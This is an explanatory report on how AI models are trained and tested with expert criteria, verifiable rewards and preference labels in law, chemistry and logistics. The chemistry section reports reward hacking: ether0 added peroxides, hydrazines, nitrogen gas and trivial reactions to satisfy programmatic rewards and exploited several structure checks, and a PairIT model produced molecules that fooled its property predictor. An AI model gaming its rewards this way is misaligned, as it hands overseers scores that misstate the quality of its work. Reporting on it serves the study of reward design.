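The lawyers' low score should be interpreted with care. Their shorter answers lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answer, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products. They also did better on four of the ten question types, where Vals AI thinks context and judgement mattered more. Nobody could ask follow-up questions, and participants were told which jurisdiction's law to search, which removed one of the harder parts of the job. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved several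 jurisdictions, although ChatGPT's did not fall.

The products in the study were not a representative sample of the market. All the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vendors with poor scores have the most reason to withdraw, so the published results probably overstate how well legal products perform, which makes ChatGPT's equal accuracy more impressive.

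### Almost every criterion, few finished tasks

The main public tests of 2026 compare models rather than the products that law firms buy. Harvey released the most demanding one, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). Each task gives a model a folder of documents and a short request, as if from a law firm partner, and the model has to produce a finished piece of work. According to Harvey, LAB has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas, with over 75,000 criteria written by experts. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion for that task.

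Vals AI runs the test independently on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon came first. It met 96.3% of the criteria but fully passed only 27.1% of the tasks. The arithmetic makes this less strange than it looks. If a task has 50 criteria and a model has a 96.3% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, the chance of meeting them all is

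0.963⁵⁰ = 0.15

or 15%. To pass half of such tasks, the model would have to meet 98.6% of the criteria.

Whether 96% is good enough depends on what is in the other 4%. Harvey's criteria cover formatting as well as facts and conclusions, and a misplaced heading fails a task just as a missed liability does. An experienced lawyer reviewing the draft would fix the heading in seconds. A missing warning about the first year of the clinic's contract is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that it was left out.

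The models' ranking also doesn't match their general ability. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models, passed 5% of the tasks, while the very cheap Muse Ember passed 25%. With 120 tasks, a score near 27% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The order of the top models therefore means little, but chance can't explain a gap of 20 points. Habits such as working through every document and putting every finding in the report may matter more here than legal reasoning.

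A model's score depends heavily on how the test counts partial success. In July, Harvey (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on the company's older test, BigLaw Bench, and 2.5% on LAB.

### Harvey's two attempts at a legal model

The company Harvey has trained legal models in two different periods. In 2024 it had a custom model for law. According to *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, Harvey dropped that model after general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, beat it on BigLaw Bench. It then built its product around models from the large laboratories.

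In 2026 Harvey resumed training models, this time open ones. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) describes a substantial project for each type of work and each law firm, with data from both people and models. The first result is Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that Harvey trained on about 1,750 tasks similar to those in LAB, with rubrics averaging 50 criteria each. Harvey used no customer data. The data vendor Mercor and others supplied material from human experts, who also reviewed and repaired model-generated tasks.

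The training method closely resembled GRPO, and the model attempted each task eight times. An LLM judge scored each attempt on the share of criteria it met and the number of legal issues it resolved, with a bonus for a perfect score.

All the results come from Harvey, the seller. Tenet passed almost twice as many of LAB's private tasks as Kimi K3 did, a gain of nine percentage points, or about 11 of 120 tasks. On a separate set of 50 contract tasks, Harvey reports a 20% increase in tasks passed over the original model, but that is a gain of two percentage points, or one task.

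Harvey also says the improvement carries over to tests Tenet was not trained on, such as the corporate law part of Mercor's APEX Agents. That comparison gives Tenet an advantage, because Tenet ran in Harvey's own software while the other models' scores came from Mercor's software. Harvey acknowledges that moving the untrained Kimi K3 into its software raised that model's score from 58.8% to 67.5%, so some of the apparent benefit of training came from the software.

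The most informative result may be the one on PRBench's hard legal questions, where training raised the score only from 36.0% to 36.8%, a statistically insignificant change. PRBench tests advice, while LAB tests work assembled from a folder of documents. Training with about 1,750 rubrics seems to have made the model more thorough at assembling such work, but not noticeably better at advising on difficult questions. Harvey has not published a version trained without the experts' material, so it's impossible to separate their contribution from that of the generated tasks.

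### Legal texts, criteria and preference labels

Access to the right texts helps with some tasks. The legal products' lead on sources came from their databases, and reference answers improved most of the LLM judges that Huang and colleagues tested. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that 23 models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local legal services, but did better at explaining the law. An up-to-date directory of those services would fix much of the referral problem. Thomson Reuters is training open models on its large store of legal information, according to Practice Source's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows*.

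But a model can know more law and still be worse at judging legal drafting. Huang and colleagues included LegalOne-8B, a model specialized in law, among their judges. On pairs of answers that tested legal knowledge, it chose correctly 83.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size. On legal drafting, it was right only 54.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while Qwen3-8B was right 70.6% of the time.

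The evidence for using lawyers' criteria is fairly good, though indirect. Cai and colleagues' reward for legal elements worked better than an answer key, and Harvey's rubrics improved performance on similar tasks. Models are not yet reliable at writing such criteria. When Huang and colleagues asked LLM judges to write a rubric before comparing two legal answers, Kimi K2.5's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 71.8%, and the other four judges' accuracy changed by little more than a point. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models' rubrics were too general, with criteria such as clarity and completeness. The reassuring answer about the clinic's contract, for example, would score well on clarity.

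There is much less evidence on lawyers' preference labels. General preferences already help a lot on tasks with known answers. Cai and colleagues had reward models pick the best of five answers. On the tasks about legal elements, a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 68.0%, one trained for those tasks reached 66.3%, and the five models that wrote the answers averaged 49.6%. But neither Cai and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues trained a model on practising lawyers' choices. Their training pairs came from scores by programs or other models. *LegalEvolver* (2026), a paper on predicting court judgments, likewise built its 20,844 pairs from a model's own attempts. These studies show how well models can do without lawyers' preferences, but not what those preferences would add on a question like the clinic's, which has no answer key.

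A law firm's past contracts may be another source of lawyers' feedback, since they record what limits on liability the firm accepted, for which clients and after how much argument. Harvey and a partner company, Engram, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to study about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of invented client files and take notes on them. The model then met over 15% more of the test's criteria when searching those files for precedents, with no lawyer labelling its answers. The test measured whether the model could find the firm's earlier work, which is easier than judging when to follow it. A model trained on a real firm's files would also learn from confidential documents that belong partly to the firm's clients.

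## In chemistry, can an experiment or a calculation replace the chemist's judgement?

Suppose a drug discovery team has a compound that blocks the right protein but hardly dissolves in water, and asks a model for variants that dissolve better. A program can check almost instantly whether a proposed variant obeys the rules of bonding. Software can estimate the variant's solubility, but only a measurement can show how well it dissolves or how much of it a reaction yields. Whether the variant is worth two weeks of a chemist's time is a matter of judgement, based on how awkward the synthesis looks and what went wrong with similar compounds.

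*MolLean* (2026), a language for writing chemical reasoning in a form that a program can verify, makes a similar distinction. The program can check changes to a structure and observations about it, but empirical estimates and choices among plausible candidates need other kinds of evidence.

### Four answers and a program

The research organization FutureHouse trained a chemistry model, ether0, almost entirely on verifiable rewards (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*). The starting point was a general open model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. ether0's answers are molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, with the hydrogen atoms left out.

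One of the tasks is to propose any plausible molecule with a given formula. Suppose the formula is C8H9NO2. The model writes four answers, each with reasoning followed by a structure. The first is paracetamol, which fits. The second is benzocaine, which has one carbon and two hydrogens too many, and the third is aspirin, which has no nitrogen. The fourth contains a ring that never closes, so it doesn't describe a molecule. A program reads the structures, counts the atoms and gives paracetamol a reward of 1 and the others 0.

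The training method is GRPO. The average reward in this group is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the paracetamol answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each of the other three gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the paracetamol answer, including its reasoning, more likely and the other three less likely. The model then tries another problem.

At times, the model learned nothing from up to 90% of groups, because all the answers in each of those groups earned the same reward. FutureHouse therefore saved problems on which the model had recently had mixed results and drew part of each batch from them. In reaction prediction, this soon raised the share of useful groups from 30% to 50–60%.

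No chemist wrote example answers for this training. FutureHouse first trained ether0 to imitate 14,021 pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a general model that solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks. It kept the wrong answers too, because it only wanted to show the model what an attempt looks like. On one task, ether0 scored zero for the first 100 training steps, then got a few answers right by chance and improved from there (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025, in *ether0*, the model's announcement).

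### Where ether0's answers came from

The paper counts 640,730 problems. (The version that Narayanan and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference counts 577,790.) Grouped by what scores the answer, they look like this:

| What scores the answer | Tasks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| A program, which accepts any molecule that meets the conditions | complete a fragment, match a formula, include given chemical groups | 168,000 |
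| A program, which compares the answer with a recorded molecule | translate a name or description, identify a natural product, predict a reaction's product | 265,000 |
| A predictive model | change a compound's solubility, propose a reaction that makes it | 183,000 |
| A multiple-choice key, mostly from measurements | safety, scent, passage into the brain, receptor binding and others | 16,000 |
| A chemist's opinion | none | 0 |

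The paper's figures for individual tasks add up to about 9,000 less than its total, but the proportions are clear enough.

Narayanan and colleagues describe all the questions and answers as based on physical experiments. Somebody has made most of the molecules, but some of the rewards rely on predictions rather than experiments. In the largest task, changing a compound's solubility, software predicts how well the proposed compound would dissolve. In the synthesis task, another model, Molecular Transformer, predicts whether the proposed reaction would make the target. Molecular Transformer predicted the right product for only 64.1% of FutureHouse's own test reactions. Some of the synthesis rewards were therefore probably wrong, although the reactions ether0 proposed may have been easier to predict than the test reactions.

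Laboratory records worked well where there were enough of them. For reaction prediction, the correct answer was the product a chemist had obtained. ether0 reached 70% accuracy after training on 46,000 examples, while Molecular Transformer had needed nearly 480,000 to reach 64.1%. When FutureHouse retrained Molecular Transformer on ether0's smaller set of reactions, its accuracy stayed below 30%.

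On the multiple-choice questions, ether0 had no such advantage, scoring 50.1% against 52.2% for OpenAI's o1. FutureHouse used about 50,000 examples per task and considers that number manageable for other sciences, but each of the measured properties had fewer than 6,000. There were 464 questions about solubility in water and 23 about photoswitches, which are molecules that change shape in light. Drug companies have many more measurements in their private records.

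ether0 beat general models such as Claude and o1 on every task with open answers. It also beat the average of four human contractors, who could use drawing software but not the internet or a database, as a working chemist would. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on a hackathon, gives a later comparison on 75 multiple-choice problems from ether0's dataset. ether0 solved 25, DeepSeek-R1 24 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12. All these general models are now well out of date, so ether0's lead says little about how today's would do. The training also had a price, as ether0 lost the ability to hold a conversation and does poorly on standard chemistry exams.

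Models from 2026 are trained in much the same way, but with different rewards. *MolRGen* (2026) has 49,000 prompts that ask for new molecules and 55,000 about the properties of known ones. Some of its rewards come from docking, a calculation of how well a molecule fits a pocket in a protein. *Logos* (2026) compares eight answers per prompt with a known molecule and gives partial credit for similar structures.

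*LatentChem* (2026) gives an answer 1 point for being in the right format, 0.5 for being a valid type of answer, such as a readable structure, and 2 for being correct. A wrong answer can therefore get 1.5 of the 3.5 points. Under GRPO, which compares answers to the same question, those 1.5 points have no effect on training once every answer gets them.

### Molecules that satisfy only the program

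A reward for producing the right chemical formula is the same for a useless molecule as for paracetamol if both have that formula. In early experiments, FutureHouse's model added peroxides (linked pairs of oxygen atoms) to reach the required number of oxygens, and hydrazines (linked pairs of nitrogen atoms) to raise the predicted solubility. Medicinal chemists, who design drugs, generally avoid both groups.

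Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, describes other tricks in *Automating Science*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. The model added nitrogen gas, which is easy to buy but takes no part in the reactions. Later it used acid-base chemistry that moved a single atom. White eventually built what the episode's notes call "a ridiculous catalog of purchasable compounds" to close the loophole.

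To check the structures themselves, FutureHouse tried handwritten rules, machine learning and QED, a formula that rates how closely a molecule's properties resemble those of known drugs. The model exploited flaws in all of them. The check that worked cuts each proposed molecule into its rings and small neighbourhoods of atoms, then rejects the molecule unless every piece appears in FutureHouse's collection of compounds that chemists had made. This check also rejects sensible molecules that contain a new kind of ring.

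Even then, the model used too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but undesirable in a drug. So FutureHouse listed six features to avoid. It removed answers with these features from some of the training examples, and in the last 50 of the final 434 training steps it gave extra reward for correct answers without them. FutureHouse had avoided asking chemists to judge individual answers, but it still needed to know what they would object to in order to write the list.

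*PairIT* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that improves existing molecules. When training rewarded only the predicted property, the model produced molecules that the predictor wrongly scored highly and that hardly resembled the starting compound. One success rate fell to 0% for passage into the brain and to 22% for activity against HIV. Either rewarding similarity to the starting molecule or rejecting any answer with a Tanimoto similarity below 0.2 fixed this. Tanimoto similarity is the number of structural features two molecules share, divided by the number of distinct features in the two combined. If one has 40 features, the other has 30 and they share 10, the similarity is 10 / (40 + 30 − 10) = 0.17, so the answer is rejected.

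Both remedies keep the model near known molecules, where predictions are more reliable, much as the penalty in InstructGPT's training kept that model close to its starting point. But drug companies often want molecules unlike those their competitors have.

Better physics may not solve the problem soon. White argues that even the most laborious simulations model the world badly, and gives the example that water has to be simulated at 330 kelvin (about 57°C) to behave as it does at room temperature. Someone also has to interpret the results. *Autonomous Chemical Mechanistic Discovery through Agentic Reasoning and Validation* (2026) describes an assistant for computational chemistry whose tasks include reading the output of Gaussian, a quantum chemistry program. Although a calculation supplies the evidence in this task, the assistant's developers still wanted experts' views on what it meant.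 To choose among the assistant's answers, they trained a reward model on 28,000 preference pairs that models had generated and experts had reviewed.

### Which molecule would you make next?

In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Choung, Vianello and colleagues at the drug company Novartis and at Microsoft tried to capture chemists' opinions directly. They asked 35 Novartis chemists to imagine they were early in the search for a drug and pick which of two molecules to follow up. The researchers deliberately kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and by instinct. Over several months, they collected more than 5,000 choices.

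Their model, MolSkill, is in effect a reward model for molecules. A neural network scores each molecule and learns from the chemists' choices using a formula like the Bradley-Terry model's. After every 1,000 choices, the team picked new pairs on which the model was least certain. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to over 0.74 with 5,000 and had not levelled off. By contrast, Qian and colleagues' LLM judge gained little from labels beyond the first 500.

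How good such a model can be depends partly on how consistent chemists' judgements are. In two preliminary rounds, the first with nine chemists and the second with 14, everyone judged the same 200 pairs of molecules. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, which for an even choice between two molecules means about 70% and 66% agreement. Each chemist also saw 20 pairs twice, and kappa with their own earlier answers was 0.60 and 0.59. The chemists were often inconsistent, but they agreed with themselves more than with each other. Carelessness alone would not produce that pattern, so some of the disagreement must come from lasting differences in taste.

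Agreement fell between rounds even though Novartis had tried to improve the questions. After the first round, chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules had obvious faults, so the team filtered out molecules with known problem groups. The fall may be chance, since there were so few chemists and their number differed between rounds. But the filter would also have removed pairs with one obviously bad molecule, on which everyone agrees. If so, the filter had already made the easy rejections, and the chemists were left with the cases on which they disagree.

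Earlier studies had found the same inconsistency. In *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*, Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram (2004) examined the lists of compounds that chemists review at the start of a drug project. According to Choung and colleagues, this study and a later one showed that chemists agreed only weakly with each other and with their own previous selections. Choung's team suspects that rating items one after another made the inconsistency worse, because people judge each item against an anchor, and that choosing between two molecules avoids this.

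*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012), the later study, also came from Novartis. It analysed how chemists had selected fragments, small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs. Individual chemists approved between 7% and 97% of the fragments, according to Chemistry World. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, approving 1% and rejecting 7%.

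Derek Lowe (2015), a columnist for *Contract Pharma*, thinks chemists disagree because each has had bad experiences with different classes of compound, so "every chemist is carrying around his or her own list" of things to reject. He also thinks that chemists mostly agree on acceptable compounds and differ over rejections, but most of the consensus on the Novartis fragments was about what to reject. Personal history could still explain why the chemists disagreed about the other 92%.

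The chemists' opinions still have some value. MolSkill's scores had a correlation of no more than about 0.4 with any standard computed property, so those calculations don't already capture what it learned. It also separated approved drugs from computer-generated molecules better than QED did, though partly because the drugs were larger. The study shows that a model can learn what chemists like, but it didn't include making and testing the preferred molecules, so it doesn't show whether chemists like the right ones.

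A learned preference is also as easy to exploit as a computed property. When Choung and colleagues used MolSkill's scores to guide a program that generates molecules, they had to stop once the scores neared the limits of the range in the training data, because beyond it the program produced odd and sometimes invalid structures.

Other researchers have since used these choices as a stand-in for expert opinion. *E-GuARD* uses MolSkill in place of a chemist to pick molecules for training another model. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* of language models turned 1,000 of the pairs into test questions. Another Novartis chemist could score only about 70% on those questions, so a model's failure to score higher would not be evidence of ignorance.

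FutureHouse also tried preference tuning, on scientific hypotheses rather than molecules, and White told Latent Space that it didn't work. People responded to a hypothesis's tone, its specific facts and whether they could act on it, and gave too little thought to what would change if it were true. FutureHouse instead began recording which of the system's discoveries users clicked on or downloaded. Those clicks and downloads still reflect human judgement, but they come from people who have some use for the result.

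### Criteria and answer keys written by chemists

Chemists agree much more when they have written criteria to judge by. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a test from the chip company Nvidia, contains 80 tasks written by professionals, and a quarter of the tasks are in chemistry. Each task calls for a report of several pages and comes with roughly 15 to 60 criteria. The chemists who wrote tasks had doctorates or equivalent experience. When two more experts in the same field checked whether answers met the criteria, kappa was 0.91 across all four fields, compared with 0.59 for PRBench.

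LLM judges agreed with experts less in chemistry than in physics. Wang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the experts' on a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing gives roughly 50. GPT-5 scored 90 in physics but 68 in chemistry, and none of the more than 40 judges scored above about 70 in chemistry. The judge they chose still came within about a point of the experts' overall scores for three models, presumably because its mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. That is good enough for ranking models but less reassuring for training, where each reward applies to a single answer.

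Answer keys, unlike criteria, leave nothing to interpret, but they can be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects very hard questions from specialists in many subjects. FutureHouse noticed errors while testing its literature-search software on the exam, so it checked the chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI. It found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Scale AI, one of the exam's organizers, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

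FutureHouse has an interest in finding errors, since a faulty exam makes its software look worse than it is. But even an 18% error rate is high for an answer key that developers might use as a verifiable reward. A model that answered every question correctly would score at most 82%, and training would push it toward the key's wrong answers on the rest. FutureHouse partly blames the exam's incentives, which favoured questions that models got wrong. A question with an incorrect key could meet that standard because a model's correct answer would be marked wrong.

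Time probably also matters. The exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Each ProfBench task took 10 to 20 hours to create, and reviewers still marked 41% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

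## In logistics, what do planners and drivers know that an optimizer does not?

A delivery company can add up the expected driving time of any route, whereas a chemist's software can only estimate how well a new molecule will dissolve. Routing, scheduling and inventory problems usually have an objective, which is a number to minimize or maximize, and constraints, which are rules the plan must obey. Once someone has written these down, a program called a solver can search for the best plan within the rules without a person having to judge it.

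Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, give a typical problem. A company must deliver at least 200 tyres to remote sites. A plane carries 10 tyres per trip and costs $1,000, while a truck carries 6 and costs $700. The budget is $22,000, and planes can't make more trips than trucks because most of the sites have no proper airport. With x plane trips and y truck trips, both whole numbers, the task is to

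minimize x + y

subject to 10x + 6y ≥ 200, 1000x + 700y ≤ 22,000 and x ≤ y

The answer is 26 trips, for example 12 by plane and 14 by truck. A language model must turn the story into these lines and into code a solver can run. If it omits the airport rule, the solver returns 20 trips, all by plane. A program compares 20 with 26 and marks the answer wrong.

The same check can miss a mistake. A model that leaves out the budget also gets 26, but its plan may be 13 trips of each kind, which costs $22,100. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) notes that the usual rewards don't check whether the code contains every required constraint, a serious weakness in vehicle routing, where there are many. Right answers from wrong formulations may still be fairly uncommon. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had experts examine 30 answers with the right final number, and all 30 formulations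 were correct.

### Training with a solver

ORLM, an early model for this work, learned by imitation. Its developers expanded 686 industry cases into 30,000 training examples, according to *Step-Opt* (2025). The cases came from textbooks on operations research, the study of how to plan such decisions mathematically, so experts had contributed them long before anyone trained the model. In results collected by *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025), a version of ORLM built on Llama 3 solved 27% of IndustryOR, a test with 100 problems from 13 industries, while Llama 3.1 without this training solved 13%.

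Chen and colleagues replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. They rewarded their model, SIRL, for using the right format, writing code that ran and reaching the right optimal value. In a second stage, they added a bonus for correct answers that used advanced techniques. A language model invented the training problems from the same textbook cases and solved each one in ten slightly different roles, such as "optimization analyst". The most common answer, rather than one written by a person, became the answer key.

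Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five tests from 37.6% to 62.1%. DeepSeek-V3, which is almost 100 times larger, averaged 61.0%. The comparison is a little unfair because Chen and colleagues had corrected some of the test problems, while most of the other models' scores came from earlier papers.

Newer methods need even fewer checked answers. OR-R1 treats the majority answer among a model's own attempts as correct, and gets strong results from as few as 100 examples, according to *COOPA* (2026). *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) presents a way to learn from solver outcomes without any verified answers. A majority vote removes random errors, but if most attempts misread the problem in the same way, it rewards the misreading.

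### Half the answers needed fixing

As in chemistry, the tests' questions and answers contain many errors. In *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), 11 experts looked for errors in the standard tests, and at least three checked each error. They found faults in at least 54% of IndustryOR's problems and 26.4% of those in NL4Opt, an easier test. Some problems lacked a sensible limit, some had badly defined numbers, and others had wrong answers.

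Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, had university teachers and doctoral students in operations research review three tests four times over a month. They corrected or clarified 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in Mamo-Complex and 41% in OptMATH. But Xiao and colleagues had reported an error rate of at least 23.7% for Mamo-Complex. The two teams probably differed on when an ambiguous problem counts as faulty, so even here experts had to make judgements.

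After the corrections, one unchanged model's accuracy rose from 40–60% to 70–90%, so much of its apparent weakness had come from errors in the tests.

Errors in training data did more damage. The same open model, GPT-OSS-20B, averaged 68.2% on the corrected tests before any extra training. Training it to imitate solutions from the original training collections lowered its average to 57.9%, while training it on the cleaned and regenerated data raised it to 81.7%.

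Most of the cleaning was automatic, but it relied on short hints that experts wrote for each type of problem after looking at where the model went wrong. For example, if total supply exceeds total demand, the model should use an inequality instead of forcing the two to match. A larger model then solved each training problem 64 times with the relevant hints, and the majority answer became the new key. Adding the hints to the question also helped other models, by up to 12.8 percentage points. Experts can therefore improve thousands of answers by writing down a recurring mistake once, without grading any of the answers themselves.

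### What the van driver knows

All these tests assume that the problem description contains everything that matters. Suppose a delivery route reaches a bakery at noon. The driver knows that the only loading bay is full by 11:00 and that the baker goes home at 11:30. The driver also knows that the man next door will sign for the baker's parcels, but only if he gets his own first. If the company's data contain none of this, a solver will schedule the noon stop anyway. The airport rule in the tyre problem must also have started as something a person knew about the sites.

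In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a public competition to learn what drivers know from their past routes. According to the announcement, quoted in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021), drivers often depart from the computed route. They know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together.

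*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the 6,112 routes that competitors received, which Amazon drivers had followed in 2018 in Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. The routes had an average of 148 stops each. Amazon labelled 2,718 of them high quality, 3,292 medium and 102 low. These labels are the company's assessment of the drivers' work, not the drivers' own opinions. They took account of delivery failures, productivity, customer satisfaction and driver experience, but Amazon has not published the exact formula.

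The final test used another 3,072 routes, all of high quality. Each competing program received the stops and had to predict the order in which the driver visited them. The score was the product of two measures of how far the predicted order differed from the real one, one of which also used travel times. A perfect match scored 0.

Cook and colleagues, who won the $100,000 first prize, began by calculating the fastest possible tour for each of 1,107 high-quality training routes. These tours averaged about 3 hours 1 minute of driving, while the drivers' tours averaged 3 hours 24 minutes, 12.9% longer. Either the drivers were wasting 23 minutes a day, or the travel times left out something they cared about.

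Amazon's zones, small planning areas with about seven stops each, were the best clue to the order in which drivers made their stops. Drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next. To predict the order of the zones, the winning program looked for the past route from the same depot that shared the most zones with the new one, giving extra weight to high-quality routes. It then penalized any tour that visited the zones in a different order from that past route.

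The zone codes revealed a further pattern. One driver went through zones 1, 2 and 3 of row D, then 3, 2 and 1 of row C, then 1 and 2 of row B, much as one might mow a lawn. The program learned to expect this too. Each rule brought its tours closer to the drivers':

| How the program orders the stops | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.915 |
| Fastest tour | 0.070 |
| Fastest tour that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
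| Also follows the zone order of a similar past route | 0.033 |
| Also follows the patterns in the zone codes | 0.020 |
| Uses the driver's real zone order, known in advance | 0.005 |

On the final test routes, an earlier version of the program scored 0.0248, and the runner-up scored 0.0353. The second and third teams also grouped stops by zone. The organizers had allowed 12 hours of computing for learning from the data, enough to train a neural network, but the winners needed 109 seconds.

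The competition mostly tested the order of the zones, so its results don't show that a few simple rules captured the drivers' expertise. Knowing the real order removes about 90% of the error that remains after grouping the stops. Knowledge about parking and particular customers matters within a zone, where it had little effect on the score. The data also contained few repeated streets, so a model could learn almost nothing about such details.

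Amazon designed the zones, and its software suggested a tour to each driver. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of what their program learned was the drivers' habits and how much was Amazon's planning. Separating the two would require the suggested tours, which Amazon did not release.

Not everything drivers do is worth copying. On the 1,107 routes, they missed 647 delivery time windows, almost as many as a program that ignored the windows, which missed 667 to 695. Making the program respect the windows worsened its final score from 0.0199 to 0.0215, because its routes then resembled the drivers' routes less, but customers waiting at home would prefer this version. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) also criticizes the competition for leaving out the total cost of a route, one of the industry's main concerns.

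### How much is a detour worth?

If a driver repeatedly takes a slower route, her choices can show how much she values whatever makes it better. Suppose route A takes 6 minutes longer than route B, and she chooses A on 80% of days. The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into the chance of a choice, also works backwards. An 80% chance corresponds to a difference of

ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

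in favour of A. Suppose also that each extra minute costs 0.1 on this scale, so that she would take the faster of two otherwise equal routes, 6 minutes apart, about 65% of the time. Route A then starts with a handicap of 0.6. Its unrecorded advantage has to make up for the handicap and still leave a lead of 1.39:

(1.39 + 0.6) / 0.1 ≈ 20 minutes

A planner could enter this into the solver as a 20-minute bonus for route A without knowing the reason for it.

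The estimate is fragile, though. If the penalty per minute is 0.2, the advantage is worth only 13 minutes. With ten recorded days, 80% means eight choices of A, and one different choice would have changed the estimate to about 14 or 28 minutes. More fundamentally, the calculation assumes that she was free to choose. If the company's software recommended A every morning, the 20 minutes may largely measure her willingness to follow instructions. And if she prefers A because it passes her favourite café, the company may not want to pay for it.

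Inverse optimization applies the same idea to whole routes by searching for hidden costs that would make the recorded route the best one. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) used it on the Amazon data and also found that the zones were key information. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) recovered readable rules that predicted new routes better than learned travel costs alone. A dispatcher can look at one of these rules and say whether it reflects parking, habit or an old instruction.

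### Client projects and simulated supply chains

The most realistic test of language models in this field is *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses 31 tasks from paid consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total, in ten industrial settings. Eleven models received the client's original materials, with identifying details removed, and could question a simulated client. A hidden program checked whether each plan obeyed all the rules and compared its objective value with that of the experts' solution, which the real client had accepted.

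When a model's plan obeyed every rule, it was about as good as the experts', with average quality between 97% and 101% of theirs. But many plans broke a rule. The best model, Grok 4.6, produced a workable plan 88% of the time, and the weakest, Hy3, 45%. On a scale where unworkable plans count as 0 and the experts' accepted solutions count as 1, Grok 4.6 scored 0.87. About 86% of its shortfall came from unworkable plans.

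The models also asked most of their questions too early. Between 87% and 98% came before the models had written any solver code, although later questions were often more useful. Up to 37% of the early questions led to a confirmed fix. For one model, Hy4 preview, the figure was 71% for questions it asked when it had a complete plan that still failed the model's own checks. People also often notice a missing fact only when a draft plan looks wrong.

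More self-checking helps only up to a point, because even a separate checking agent can't check a rule it hasn't been given. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *VERAS* that when a model writes both the plan and the test for it, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Their system adds a separate checking agent and passed 43.0% of the tasks on the ORAgentBench benchmark, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's Codex using the same language model.

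Wang and colleagues' simulated client had a list of relevant facts compiled in advance by experts. A real warehouse manager has no such list and may not think to mention that one customer never accepts deliveries on market days. The test therefore measures whether models ask for facts that experts have already identified, which is easier than drawing out facts that the client takes for granted. The real clients had also approved only the experts' solutions and did not look at the models' plans.

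Other recent evaluations are further from practitioners' judgement. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that AI agents can outperform human teams on cost in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. *MANGO Arena* (2026) tests three small models in a similar simulation, with and without a supplier disruption, and compares them with scripted players. *SupChain-Bench* (2026) covers knowledge of the field and tasks such as cancelling an order. Good results on these tests are useful evidence that a model can calculate and follow procedures, but they don't show whether it would respect unwritten agreements with suppliers, which the simulations leave out.

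### Nobody has published the planners' preferences

No public study appears to have used planners', dispatchers' or drivers' choices between language models' plans to train or test a model. Among the nearest attempts, *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) used volunteers to record whether routes on a map crossed a railway or a pedestrian area, which anyone can see. LLMOPT, a model that Xiao and colleagues describe, used a form of preference tuning, but its task was to formulate a stated problem, not to choose between workable plans. GDPval may include some logistics work, but it is a broad test rather than a collection of planners' preferences.

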